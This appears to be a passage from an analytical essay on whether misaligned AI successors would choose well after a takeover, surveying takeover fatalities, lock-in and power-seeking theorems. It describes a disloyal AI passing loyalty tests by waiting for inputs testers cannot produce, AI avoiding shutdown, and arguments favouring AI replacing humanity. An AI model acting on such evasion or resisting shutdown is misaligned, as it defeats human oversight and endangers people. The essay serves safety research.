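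Without one, small differences in what AIs want can have large effects. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal. One invests everything in growth and expands by 2% a year. The other spends some of its resources on something it values for its own sake, such as art or the welfare of its members, and expands by 1.8%. After 1,000 years the first group is about 7 times as large as the second, and after 5,000 years about 18,000 times. The civilization started out caring partly about art or welfare and now cares almost entirely about growth, even though neither group changed its values.

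This kind of selection has limits. The paperclip AI and the staple AI both do best by growing first and manufacturing later, so competition may not favour either. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise by default if AI systems became equally good at gathering resources whatever they ultimately wanted. Growth also has physical limits, and MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are so easy to defend that their holders can keep them indefinitely. Competition would then stop changing the distribution of power, and the groups that were strongest when settlement began could keep most of the resources.

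Competing AIs could lack the ability to act together, which Rozendal included among the requirements for option value. Each might understand where their civilization was heading, and some might even dislike it. But an AI that stops expanding for the sake of everyone's future loses ground to those that carry on, so all may continue towards a result that none of them wants.

Distance could permanently prevent a change of course. As one example of lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues describe a civilization in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions, after which global coordination may never be feasible again. Such a civilization has no ruler who could change its course.

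AIs might be better than humans at avoiding the problem, because they could build a new AI to hold them to an agreement. MacAskill describes a treaty between two countries that is written into the goals of every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides, and each side can inspect the other's systems. Rival AIs could do the same before their colonists set out. They could then choose a common course, probably a compromise among their own goals. They would also be close to having a single ruler again, because none of them could overrule the enforcer.

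### Dissenting AIs as reformers

Human tyrannies have sometimes fallen because people inside them changed their minds. Soldiers refused to fire, or officials who had stopped believing in the system let it collapse. An AI civilization might also contain dissenters, such as copies whose values had drifted or AIs from another developer on the losing side.

Dissenters would have little chance under a single ruler. Finnveden and colleagues divide successful rebellions into those that a regime's essential supporters start or permit and those that succeed despite their resistance. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would rule out the first kind. A large enough advantage in numbers and weapons would prevent the second, and a dominant institution could manufacture loyal AIs until they far outnumbered everyone else. It might not even need much surveillance, because, as MacAskill points out, a ruler who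 designs the population can give it values that make it endorse the regime.

A ruler could also search the minds of its AI subjects for dissent. It could run copies of an AI through thousands of simulated crises, read its internal computations, or alter its beliefs so that the AI was sure nobody was testing it. A human conspirator can keep a secret during an interrogation, but an AI would find this harder because the interrogator could try a different line of questioning on each copy.

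A disloyal AI could, however, pass every behavioural test by acting loyally until it saw an input that the testers were unable to produce. The standard example is the two prime factors of a very large number. The testers may be unable to find them, but an AI that was shown them could check them with one multiplication. Finnveden and colleagues propose to close this gap by supervising any AI that meets an unprecedented input, and by inspecting its internal workings directly. It is uncertain whether inspection could be reliable enough. They think it more likely than not that an institution that selected its AIs for transparency, and accepted large sacrifices to get it, could eventually make them highly transparent.

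Dissenters would have better prospects among competing AIs, where they could control their own territory and use it to bargain. But a dissenter would be useful to us only if it had some of our values. If a faction of the paperclip civilization wanted staples instead, its successful revolt would not help us. A dissenter with some of our values is most plausible if at least one developer had partly succeeded at alignment before the takeover. If that AI held a small share of power, it could trade for concessions that were minor to the others, such as sparing a planet or treating some class of minds better.

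### Humans who survive

Surviving humans are the only candidates we could expect to share much of our outlook, so their number and power both matter. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance that every human dies within 300 years at about 25%. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

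Most of the extinction risk in his estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. AIs that build very fast could boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. The takeover itself adds about 5 points, since killing most people might make it easier for AIs to win or stay in power. Another 4 points come from AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

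The total is not higher because keeping humans alive would require very little sacrifice from such an AI. Greenblatt thinks it would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared about humans very slightly, or expected somebody else to reward it for sparing them, would therefore have enough reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have such a motive, and about a 20% chance that the motive would be too weak to save people. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have a motive strong enough to save them.

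A weak motive can fail because of competition. If several AIs are racing to expand and cannot coordinate, an AI that slows down for the sake of humans may lose a large share of its resources to the others. An AI could also be so impatient that it would see even a month's delay as a large loss. Or it could never get around to acting on such a tiny priority.

One commenter on the notes thought the 85% was much too high. The commenter put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance of it getting such a preference from its training at only about 1%. The commenter argued that alignment would have to go well in many respects for an AI to care about humans in a way that people would welcome, and that if it had gone that well, there would probably be no takeover.

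The same comment contains an example of why survivors might own almost nothing. Suppose an AI counts each human killed as a loss of 1 point. It values a star that humans use in their own way at 10 points, and a star it uses itself at 1,000. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would rather give up as many as 8 million stars than kill everyone. But giving the survivors one star beyond what they need to live would mean losing 1,000 points to gain 10, so it would give them nothing extra.

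People in that position could study ethics for a million years and decide wisely about their own affairs, but the AI would decide everything else. If value were proportional to resources, the option worth 50 in the earlier example would be worth 0.05 with a thousandth of the resources and 0.00000005 with a billionth.

Humans might have more influence in the early years. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could benefit from not killing people during a transitional period, while human allies were still useful to it. Those allies could bargain for as long as the AI needed their help, provided they noticed what was happening in time and could enforce the deal. By his definition, the takeover would not yet be complete, because humans would still hold some power.

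Survivors could also lose the ability to judge well whether a civilization should continue. An AI with strong preferences about humans might rewire everyone to approve of it, though this is unlikely, and Greenblatt counts it as death. A gentler AI could control all the information people received, so that they were free to choose but knew only what it had told them.

### Humans whom the AIs bring back

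An AI civilization might re-create humans after they died out. If it had scanned people's brains first, it could run the scans as uploads. Without scans, it could make new people from genetic records or simulate human-like minds. Greenblatt leaves such cases out of his estimates when the new humans do not really descend from people alive today.

An AI that restored humans after a takeover would already rule the world, and it would decide how many to bring back, what to tell them, how long to run them and whether to give them any power. It would also need a reason to restore them. It might want to know what humans would have thought, or it might have promised another civilization to preserve them, but neither reason would require giving them authority.

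Humans could still change course if the AI's goal referred decisions back to them. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that stores emulated people as its highest judges, starts them up from scratch when a hard case arises, and follows their verdict. These people could change the course of a civilization even if everyone else from their time was dead. But an AI that gave humans the last word would have kept much of what alignment was supposed to achieve. An ordinary misaligned AI might start up the same emulated people to ask for information, but ignore any advice that conflicted with its goals.

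## Whether misaligned successors would choose well

Suppose humans have died out and some AI, or group of AIs, can change course. The value of this freedom to us depends on how often the AI would choose what we would choose after reflection.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked the closely related question of which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He saw two ways a universe full of AIs could turn out well. The AIs could share our preferences, or they could flourish on their own terms, so that we would be happy for them even though they wanted different things. He spent most of his time on the first and considered the second a plausible Plan B.

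Christiano's test for a good successor was whether he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, a successor passes only if it is worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would, on average, recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. So he did not expect a typical unaligned AI to pass, but he thought some would.

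### Being good and wanting good

Christiano distinguished being a moral patient from having preferences that are good to satisfy, two properties that are easy to confuse. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* (2023), a commentary on the essay, compares the problem to our relations with other animals, whose capacity to suffer gives us a reason to care about them. Most people think a dog's pain matters, but they don't think dogs should make decisions for civilization, such as whether to settle space.

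An AI's capacity for feeling and its concern for good lives can each occur without the other. One AI might feel joy whenever it makes a paperclip, while another has no feelings but wants the universe to contain good lives. Suppose each runs a civilization and discovers that its factories depend on billions of small worker minds in constant pain. The joyful AI would have no reason to shut the factories, since they would still be making paperclips, but the unfeeling AI would shut them at once. The first AI's joy adds some value to its civilization, but it doesn't affect how that AI responds to the workers' pain.

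Only an AI's preferences directly affect how it would use an option. Consciousness could matter indirectly, if beings that feel pain are more likely to care about the pain of others.

Christiano worried that compassionate people would slide from "we should care about the welfare of AI" to "we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses". Developers will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, and an AI with the motives of a soft-drink company might become better than humans at seeming human. Anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy would then look like a monster. He also acknowledged the opposite risk, that people will be cruel to AIs that deserve sympathy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, likewise treat unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI as two dangers, and argue that avoiding both would be extremely hard if we create AIs that merit moral consideration.

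### A civilization that passes the test

To show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described a way to make one. He admitted the method was completely impractical. Humans would simulate the Earth and keep rerunning evolution until it produced an intelligent civilization. Just before that civilization reached our level of maturity, they would show it the real world and hand it control. The simulated people would probably be safer than we are, because they might think a thousand times faster and an ecological disaster could not easily kill them.

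If every civilization in the universe does the same, each gives up its home and gets another inside someone else's simulation, and none has to run the 10% risk of extinction.

Some civilizations will take what others offer and give nothing back. Suppose half of all civilizations are "nice", meaning they would hand over their world, and half are "mean". If the nice ones hand their worlds over to whichever civilization evolves first, half of those worlds go to mean civilizations. The mean ones also keep their own, so they end up with 75% of all worlds and the nice ones with 25%.

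Christiano's solution was to test the simulated civilization before letting it out, and to hand over only to one that would have done the same for others. The nice civilizations then swap worlds among themselves and keep their 50%. The test has to check that a civilization would also run the test, not just that it is generous, because one that would give its world to anybody is no better a recipient than one chosen at random.

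He thought this should appeal even to someone who considers only the consequences of their own actions. People deciding whether to let a simulated civilization out cannot be sure that they are not in a simulation themselves, with somebody watching how they decide. But the appeal depends on how well the watchers can judge. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* raises the possibility that a simulated civilization would only pretend to be nice.

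The example gives more reason to think that a misaligned successor could use its options well than that it probably would. A civilization that evolved as ours did would have raised children, kept and broken promises, and argued about right and wrong. If it discovered that its future was going badly, it might well see the problem roughly as we would. Christiano found the argument very compelling for an AI drawn from the same range of possible civilizations as ourselves, but he expected real AIs to be different. Developers make them by adjusting a network until it performs well, which is a very different history. And a misaligned successor that seized power would have taken control that nobody offered it, without passing any test of cooperation.

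### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed values

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz place the values of future agents on a scale. Parallel values, at one end, agree exactly with our reflected preferences. Agents with orthogonal values, in the middle, are indifferent to what we care about. Agents with anti-parallel values, at the other end, see good exactly where we see bad.

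They think opposed values are unlikely because there are so many things an agent could want. To oppose us exactly, an agent would have to care about the same things we do, in the same proportions, but want the opposite of each. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing life, just as we have no particular dislike of paperclips.

If value is complicated, an agent's random values will rarely be opposed to ours. Suppose its values are random weights on 100 independent features of the world. The correlation between its ranking of futures and ours will usually be within about 0.1 of zero, and the chance of a correlation below −0.5 is less than one in a million. With only two features, that chance is one in three, so someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter should be less sure that opposition is rare.

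The same calculation makes strong *agreement* rare. Random values are as likely to lean towards ours as away from them, so the average correlation is zero, and delegating to an agent with such values is worth nothing on average. The size of the space of possible values is therefore a reason to think a successor's values probably won't be strongly opposed to ours, but we should expect a positive correlation only if something pulls its values towards ours.

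Brauner and Grosse-Holz do propose moral reflection as such a cause. Later agents may have more time to think, better philosophy and new kinds of evidence, such as machines that let one being sample another's experience. If they care about moral reflection, they should on average end up nearer to our reflected preferences than to the opposite. In one rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to values parallel to ours as to opposed ones, though most of their resources could still go to neither.

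All this depends on the agents caring about reflection, and the article gives misaligned AI as an example of agents that might not resemble humans at all. Even our own descendants might become unlike us, and digital minds could do so very quickly because they would lack the brain structure that keeps human cultures similar to one another.

Orthogonal values are not automatically harmless either, since an agent that ignores us can still do great damage as a side effect.

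### The case for optimism

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, gave one of the fullest arguments that misaligned successors might do about as well as humans. He judged outcomes by total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, no matter whose it is. On this view, whether AIs share human preferences matters only if it affects how much well-being the future contains.

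Barnett first considered whether unaligned AIs would be conscious, and thought they probably would be. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. Barnett could therefore imagine a civilization of paperclip maximizers that take conscious satisfaction in their work. He did not see why an AI's wish for a paperclip should be much less worthy than a person's wish for a luxury watch.

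Developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable. Barnett expected these ideas to strongly shape an AI's preferences, even if those preferences did not match what its developers wanted. An AI that had learned about the world from novels, court cases and advice columns would be unlikely to want only paperclips.

Barnett's third argument was that few people are total utilitarians. When humans create large numbers of conscious beings, they mostly do it for non-utilitarian reasons, such as producing meat. Many people want to leave wild habitats alone even though the animals in them suffer. Barnett expected that people with aligned AI would mainly use it to make themselves and their families richer. Unaligned AIs could do better than that by utilitarian standards without being especially altruistic. He thought it fairly plausible, with a probability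 above 30%, that alignment work is harmful by those standards, although he supported the work for the sake of people alive today.

Some philosophers are more welcoming still. Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. He started from the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even when this changes who those generations will be. Human lives are far from ideal, since we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to one another. If the same land, energy and materials could support artificial beings who were much better off, the decent thing would be to let them take over. Shiller ruled out force and suicide. He proposed that the last generations of humans could have fewer children,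 or none, and live out their lives alongside their successors.

He answered the objection that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful by saying that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them. He thought starting afresh would probably be easier than perfecting humans, because evolution did not design our bodies for repair. If the world needed humans for variety, he thought a few small communities would be enough.

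The artificial successors Shiller imagined would probably use their freedom well. They could be wise, rational and deeply caring, without the biases evolution left in us. But he assumed that we will be able to give artificial minds whatever morally relevant traits we wish, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. If we could do that, we would have little reason to expect a misaligned successor. His argument therefore supports handing over to successors we have designed this way, and we can't apply his optimism to a takeover by misaligned AI.

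The comparison between AIs and children has a similar weakness. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that making beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That may be a good reason to want such offspring, but it doesn't show that they would choose well, since parents can find meaning in children who make terrible decisions.

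Christiano thought comparing AIs to the corporations we create was just as accurate as comparing them to our children. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he imagined an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximizes profit, or some strange descendant of profit. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* finds faults in both analogies. Children share our biology and much of our experience, and nobody can copy them a million times. Corporations have no feelings of their own and operate under laws that a state enforces.

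This last difference makes the corporation a more worrying model for option value. When a company finds out that its product is poisoning people, it may withdraw it because regulators, customers or its own staff force it to, even if its managers care only about profit. Corporations correct their mistakes in large part because of people who care about something other than the corporation's goal. After human extinction, an automated PepsiCo would need some other reason to correct its mistakes.

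### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with him about where the future's value would come from. Greenblatt argued that an economy might contain vast numbers of conscious workers and consumers, but nobody would be designing their lives to be as good as possible. He expected nearly all the value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, because a computer optimized for good experiences could hold far more of them than one built to run a factory.

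If so, it matters less that most people are not utilitarians. Suppose that 10% of people think hard about ethics and want to use enormous amounts of computation to do good, while the other 90% compete for status. They might spend their wealth on land on Earth or on owning the prettiest stars, and the 10% could then buy most of the universe's computing power quite cheaply. The selfishness of other humans is no reason to prefer AIs, since AIs might be selfish too. So the comparison depends on the minority who reflect and on what they conclude.

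Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans to converge substantially on views like his. He expected much less convergence from AIs, because current training might give them messy, complicated and specific goals, and they might not care about the things he cares about. He guessed that leaving the future to other humans would achieve 5 to 20% of what he would ideally want, and that leaving it to unaligned AIs would achieve 1 to 5%.

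These are guesses, and other guesses are less pessimistic. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked people who work on alignment whether they thought a misaligned AI's world would be worth roughly nothing. One reply put the loss from human control at only about a third and the value of AI control at about a ninth, excluding any gains from trade with other civilizations. The respondent called these numbers incredibly unconfident.

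Barnett asked why Greenblatt was willing to leave his reflection to other humans but not to AIs. If the conclusions of reflection are what matter, an AI that started with different preferences but reached the same conclusions should be just as good. Greenblatt agreed that he would be happy with any successor that reached the same conclusions, but he thought humans were more likely to do so. Barnett, who does not believe in objective moral truths, replied that there are many ways to reflect and that he saw no reason why most of them should lead to roughly the same conclusions.

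This doubt helps the case for AIs less than it may seem to. If reflection leads everybody to the same conclusions, humans and AIs that reflect will both choose well. If it leads everybody to different conclusions, neither will choose well by our standards. The gap between humans and AIs is largest if reflection brings together only those who started out fairly similar, which is roughly what Greenblatt believes.

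### How much human writing could help

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, used a toy model to explain why people who already have values should worry about resampling them. In the model, a million sets of values are compatible with our moral concepts, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's. An aligned AI that serves all 1,000 equally gives Shah's values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI picks *S* sets at random from the million and gives each a weight of 1/*S*. The chance that it picks Shah's is *S*/1,000,000, so their expected weight is 1 in a million whatever *S* is, which is a thousandth of their weight under human control.

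Barnett objected that the next generation of humans will also have different values, and that few people think of their grandchildren as a catastrophe. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI, so his values should correlate more closely with theirs.

The model leaves out Barnett's best argument, that the AI's choice of values would not be random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training on human writing leads the AI to pick from the 1,000 sets of values that humans hold. The expected weight on Shah's values then rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times what a random draw would give him but only a tenth of what he gets under human control. So even a weak tendency for AIs to absorb human values, and not just human ideas about values, would account for nearly all the agreement we could expect.

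The strength of the tendency depends on how far knowing a value leads to holding it. A historian can explain why a medieval knight thought an insult had to be avenged without feeling any urge to avenge one. Barnett accepted that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, but saw no particular reason to expect its preferences to be random.

Shah thought that people have utilitarian sympathies largely because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs might lack. In animals, the same brain has to learn and act, so an animal has to feel the pain that teaches it. An AI is usually trained by a separate program that adjusts its network, and the network never receives its score as an input. Shah gave about a 20% chance that feeling pleasure and pain solves a problem like this, which animals have and AIs don't.

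Barnett replied that AIs would at least be able to model what others feel, since this is so useful. He said they might not share those feelings, but that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, whom he described as having less of this emotional empathy. Shah found this unconvincing because nearly all humans have some emotional empathy, so differences among them are weak evidence about a mind that has none.

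Barnett and Shah disagreed partly because they meant different things by "unaligned". Barnett had in mind the AIs that companies would build anyway if all alignment researchers quit tomorrow. Developers would still train these AIs to be helpful and pleasant, because nobody would buy them otherwise. The AIs would be unaligned only in the way an employee might be, fitting in well enough without sharing all the employer's preferences. Shah said he might agree with much of Barnett's case under this definition, since building such AIs would mean alignment had been fairly successful.

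But the AI that replaces humanity would not be a typical member of this group. The reply to Neyman that gave the figure of a ninth also pointed out that we should judge an AI's likely values *given that it seized power*, which is evidence that its makers failed to instil the values they wanted. The effect could be large. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unaligned AIs are like Barnett's employees and 100 are truly alien. If 1% of the employees and 30% of the aliens would take over given the chance, we should expect 9 takeovers by employees and 30 by aliens, so about 77% of takeovers would be by aliens.

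The selection is weaker if humans die out for some other reason and leave ordinary AIs behind, or if AIs take control mainly because of their situation. An AI might also seize power because it cares strongly about something good and doesn't trust humans with it. Barnett's optimism fits these cases better than it fits a typical takeover.

### The hope that reason leads to moral truth

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to become good by itself. If there are moral truths, and cleverer beings are better at finding truths, then an AI much cleverer than us should have a better grasp of moral truths, such as that pointless suffering is bad. It would then act on them, whatever its makers had trained it to want. On this view, human extinction might even improve decisions about the future, because better moral thinkers would make them.

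The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonality" here describes the relation between intelligence and goals, not between an AI's values and ours.) A paperclip maximizer could work out the correct theory of ethics and still go back to making paperclips, as an atheist can become an expert on canon law without following it.

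Defenders of moral convergence can answer that the AI would not really have understood morality. Many philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it. If they are right, an AI that feels no such motivation has not made a moral judgement. But the AI would not need to make one, because it could do everything it wanted by predicting what people who make moral judgements would say. A view about what counts as a sincere judgement would not give it a reason to start making moral judgements itself.

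The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it is about which minds are possible and not which minds people will actually build. The same training produces an AI's abilities and its goals, so the two may well be connected in practice. A person who accepts the thesis can't assume that intelligence alone guarantees human values, but can still agree with Barnett that AIs trained on human writing will probably have some.

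Even an AI that found moral truth and acted on it would choose well by our standards only if our own reflection would lead us to the same truth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that our reflected preferences depend partly on being human, for example on our culture or the structure of our brains. Several people who read an early draft said they expected theirs not to depend on anything specifically human. Anyone who shares that expectation has more reason to trust an alien successor that reflects, but the successor would still have to want to reflect.

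### What would make their choices track ours

A misaligned successor's choices will correlate positively with our reflected preferences only if it comes to hold some human values itself, rather than just knowing about them, and if those values survive the selection that a takeover involves. Complete agreement isn't necessary. A successor that mostly wanted paperclips but cared a little about suffering would have a reason to change course when it learned that its factories caused suffering, provided that stopping didn't mean giving up too many paperclips.

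The successor also has to regard some of its values as open to correction. An AI that treated our current moral opinions as final would agree with us today, but it might reject the conclusions we would reach after another thousand years of thought. An AI that wanted to do what is right, and thought it might be wrong about what that is, could end up closer to what we would prefer after reflection, even if it started further from our current opinions. It would also benefit more from the extra intelligence and time that make delegation attractive. But it would converge with us only if its way of reflecting were fairly similar to ours, or if very different minds can discover moral truth and care about it.

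Training on human writing makes a successor's values more likely to correlate positively with ours than random values would be, and no comparable force pushes them towards the exact opposite of ours. It is therefore reasonable to expect a weak positive correlation on average, before counting the harm that an indifferent successor might do. But that average could combine a minority of successors that share a good deal with us and a majority that share almost nothing.

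Barnett's case for AI welfare does little to change this. In the example where the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, suppose that the successors' own happy lives contribute +20 either way. The rest comes from the worker minds they create, worth either +80 or −120. Successors who care only about their own happiness continue in both cases, so the expected value is 0. Successors who also care about the workers would stop in the bad case, giving up their own +20 to prevent the −120, so the expected value is 50. Until they stop, their lives are as good as those of the first group.

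In the comments on Barnett's essay, one reader argued that even total utilitarians should support alignment to keep their options open. Barnett replied that this arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. Greenblatt thought the following claim lay behind the disagreement: if most value is a by-product of economic activity, and nobody with power is trying to produce it, there is hardly any option value to preserve under humans or AIs. Barnett at first accepted most of this description, but then withdrew his support for the part about by-products, saying he had no strong view on where most of the value would come from.

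Greenblatt's point holds even if Barnett doesn't accept it as a summary of his position. A civilization could be full of happy minds only because they are efficient workers. If a more efficient design suffered, the civilization would switch to it. The suffering would give it no reason to switch back, because it never valued its workers' happiness for its own sake.

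## How a successor's freedom to act can make things worse

The option value argument rests on the hope that survivors will learn new things and change course. A civilization that switched to workers that suffer because they were more efficient would be doing exactly that, but its discoveries would make the future worse by our values, so its option value would be negative for us.

A successor's freedom to act can make things worse even if the successor isn't cruel. It only needs a goal, several ways to pursue it, and no concern for how the most effective way affects anyone else.

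### Why very different agents would keep their options open

Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to prove theorems. Both would benefit from more energy and computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently, unless designers explicitly counteract these drives. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

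These arguments were informal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of one part of them. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, with a reward function that represents its goal by giving each state a value. They define the agent's power in a state as roughly the value it could obtain from there by acting perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions.

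For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two spots and stay forever in whichever it prefers. We don't know its goal, so we give each of the three final states a random reward between 0 and 1. Switching off gives an average reward of 1/2. In the room, the agent can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power there. Three different rewards can be arranged across the three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. With 99 spots in the room, entering would be best in 99% of the arrangements.

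The theorem generalizes this. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of futures that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the first set contains a copy of the second, meaning that relabelling states could turn the second set into part of the first. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

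The theorem assumes an agent that acts perfectly in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" is also calculated by weighting every shuffle equally, while real developers try to choose good rewards. The theorem is about keeping options available, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They say nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

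Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting the ways an agent's preferences could be shuffled reveals little about how the agent will behave. Someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have those preferences by luck, even though swapping the two would produce a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shuffles that would produce a criminal, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

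Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. So either we could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

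In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and reaches a more mixed result. Suppose the agent sees a different prize every day and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. Gallow therefore agrees that random desires favour having more choices later, and finds that they often favour keeping one's desires too. But he finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival. The tendency towards more choices would favour Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ended the game and surviving roulette brought another choice. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim about keeping desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

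These objections weaken the prediction that AI will take over more than they weaken predictions about an AI that already has. An AI that has seized control of the world has shown that it will go to great lengths for power, so we don't need a theorem to expect it to value its options. We would have no such evidence about ordinary AIs left behind after a pandemic killed everyone.

### Option value for the successor and for us

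Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean an agent's option value *for itself*. In theory, an extra option can't reduce this value, because the agent can ignore it, but Gallow points out that in practice more options take more thought to weigh and may provoke rivals. An agent can also keep its plans flexible while its goal stays fixed.

A successor can expect to gain, by its own standards, from being able to choose, but this flexibility may be good or bad for us. In the earlier formula, our gain has the same sign as ρ, the correlation between its valuation and ours.

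ρ can be negative even though random values are rarely opposed to ours, because it compares how we and the successor rank whole futures, including their side effects. Suppose the successor cares only about paperclips and we care only about preventing suffering. These values are orthogonal, but if the projects that make the most paperclips also tend to cause the most suffering, with a correlation of 0.5, then ρ is −0.5, and the successor's freedom makes things worse by our values on average. The general worry that pursuing a harmless goal can have very harmful side effects goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom, according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

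The correlation could also go the other way. The best paperclip factories might be the ones with the least suffering, in which case an indifferent successor's freedom would benefit us. So anyone arguing for inversion needs a reason to think that what is useful to the successor will tend to be bad by our standards.

### A test for inversion

To tell whether an option has been destroyed or inverted, we can compare the successor with an imaginary twin that has the same goal and starting resources but has to stick to its first plan whatever it learns. The option has been destroyed if the two are equally bad for us, and inverted if the successor is worse than the twin. A terrible future alone doesn't show inversion, because the twin might have produced one just as bad.

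The table gives invented values, by our standards, for four successors.

| Successor | Value if bound to its first plan | Value if free to learn and change plans | Option value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses as we would | 0 | 50 | Preserved |
| Does the same harm whatever it learns | −60 | −60 | Destroyed |
| Learns more harmful methods | −10 | −60 | Inverted |
| Learns less harmful methods | −60 | −10 | Preserved by luck |

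The first row is the earlier example in which the future is worth +100 or −100. The second and third successors produce equally bad futures, but making the second less flexible would gain us nothing, while making the third less flexible would gain us 50. The safeguards that could halt a civilization's philosophy or technology would therefore protect us from the third successor, but they would also waste the first one's ability to learn.

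The future can still be good with an inverted option. If a successor's first plan was worth 80 and its discoveries reduced this to 30, its freedom lowered the value of the future by 50, but we might still be glad that the successor existed.

### Suffering workers and simulations

A ruling AI might build other minds to do its work. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) suggests that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since animals evolved it to do this. An AI might give its robots or programs something similar if that made them work better. Humans also evolved to feel empathy for one another, but a ruler with no equals might have no practical reason to care how its workers feel.

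The workers might also lack pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as escaping when we are afraid. Positive emotions, she suggested, encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. If an AI supplied its workers with everything they needed for the job, they might not need joy, though their fear could still be useful to the AI.

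Simulations could be another source of suffering. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations, and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth many times to estimate its chances of meeting other civilizations, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time.

For this to happen on a large scale, digital minds must be able to suffer, the AI must find such minds useful, and it must care too little about their suffering to spend resources on an alternative. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, are about as probable as extinction, but they give no figure for this route or any other. Few of the AI's programs may suffer if suffering requires a special kind of self-model, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, a large civilization could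 contain enormous numbers of suffering minds without anyone intending it.

The best reply is that the search for efficiency may remove the suffering. In an essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, Ben West wrote that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and growing meat from cells could one day be cheaper than keeping animals. An AI might likewise find that workers without feelings were faster and more reliable. But Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. Hanson expects hard-working uploads to be generally happy, though Sotala and Gloor observe that his prediction depends on what is profitable also happening to be good for the workers.

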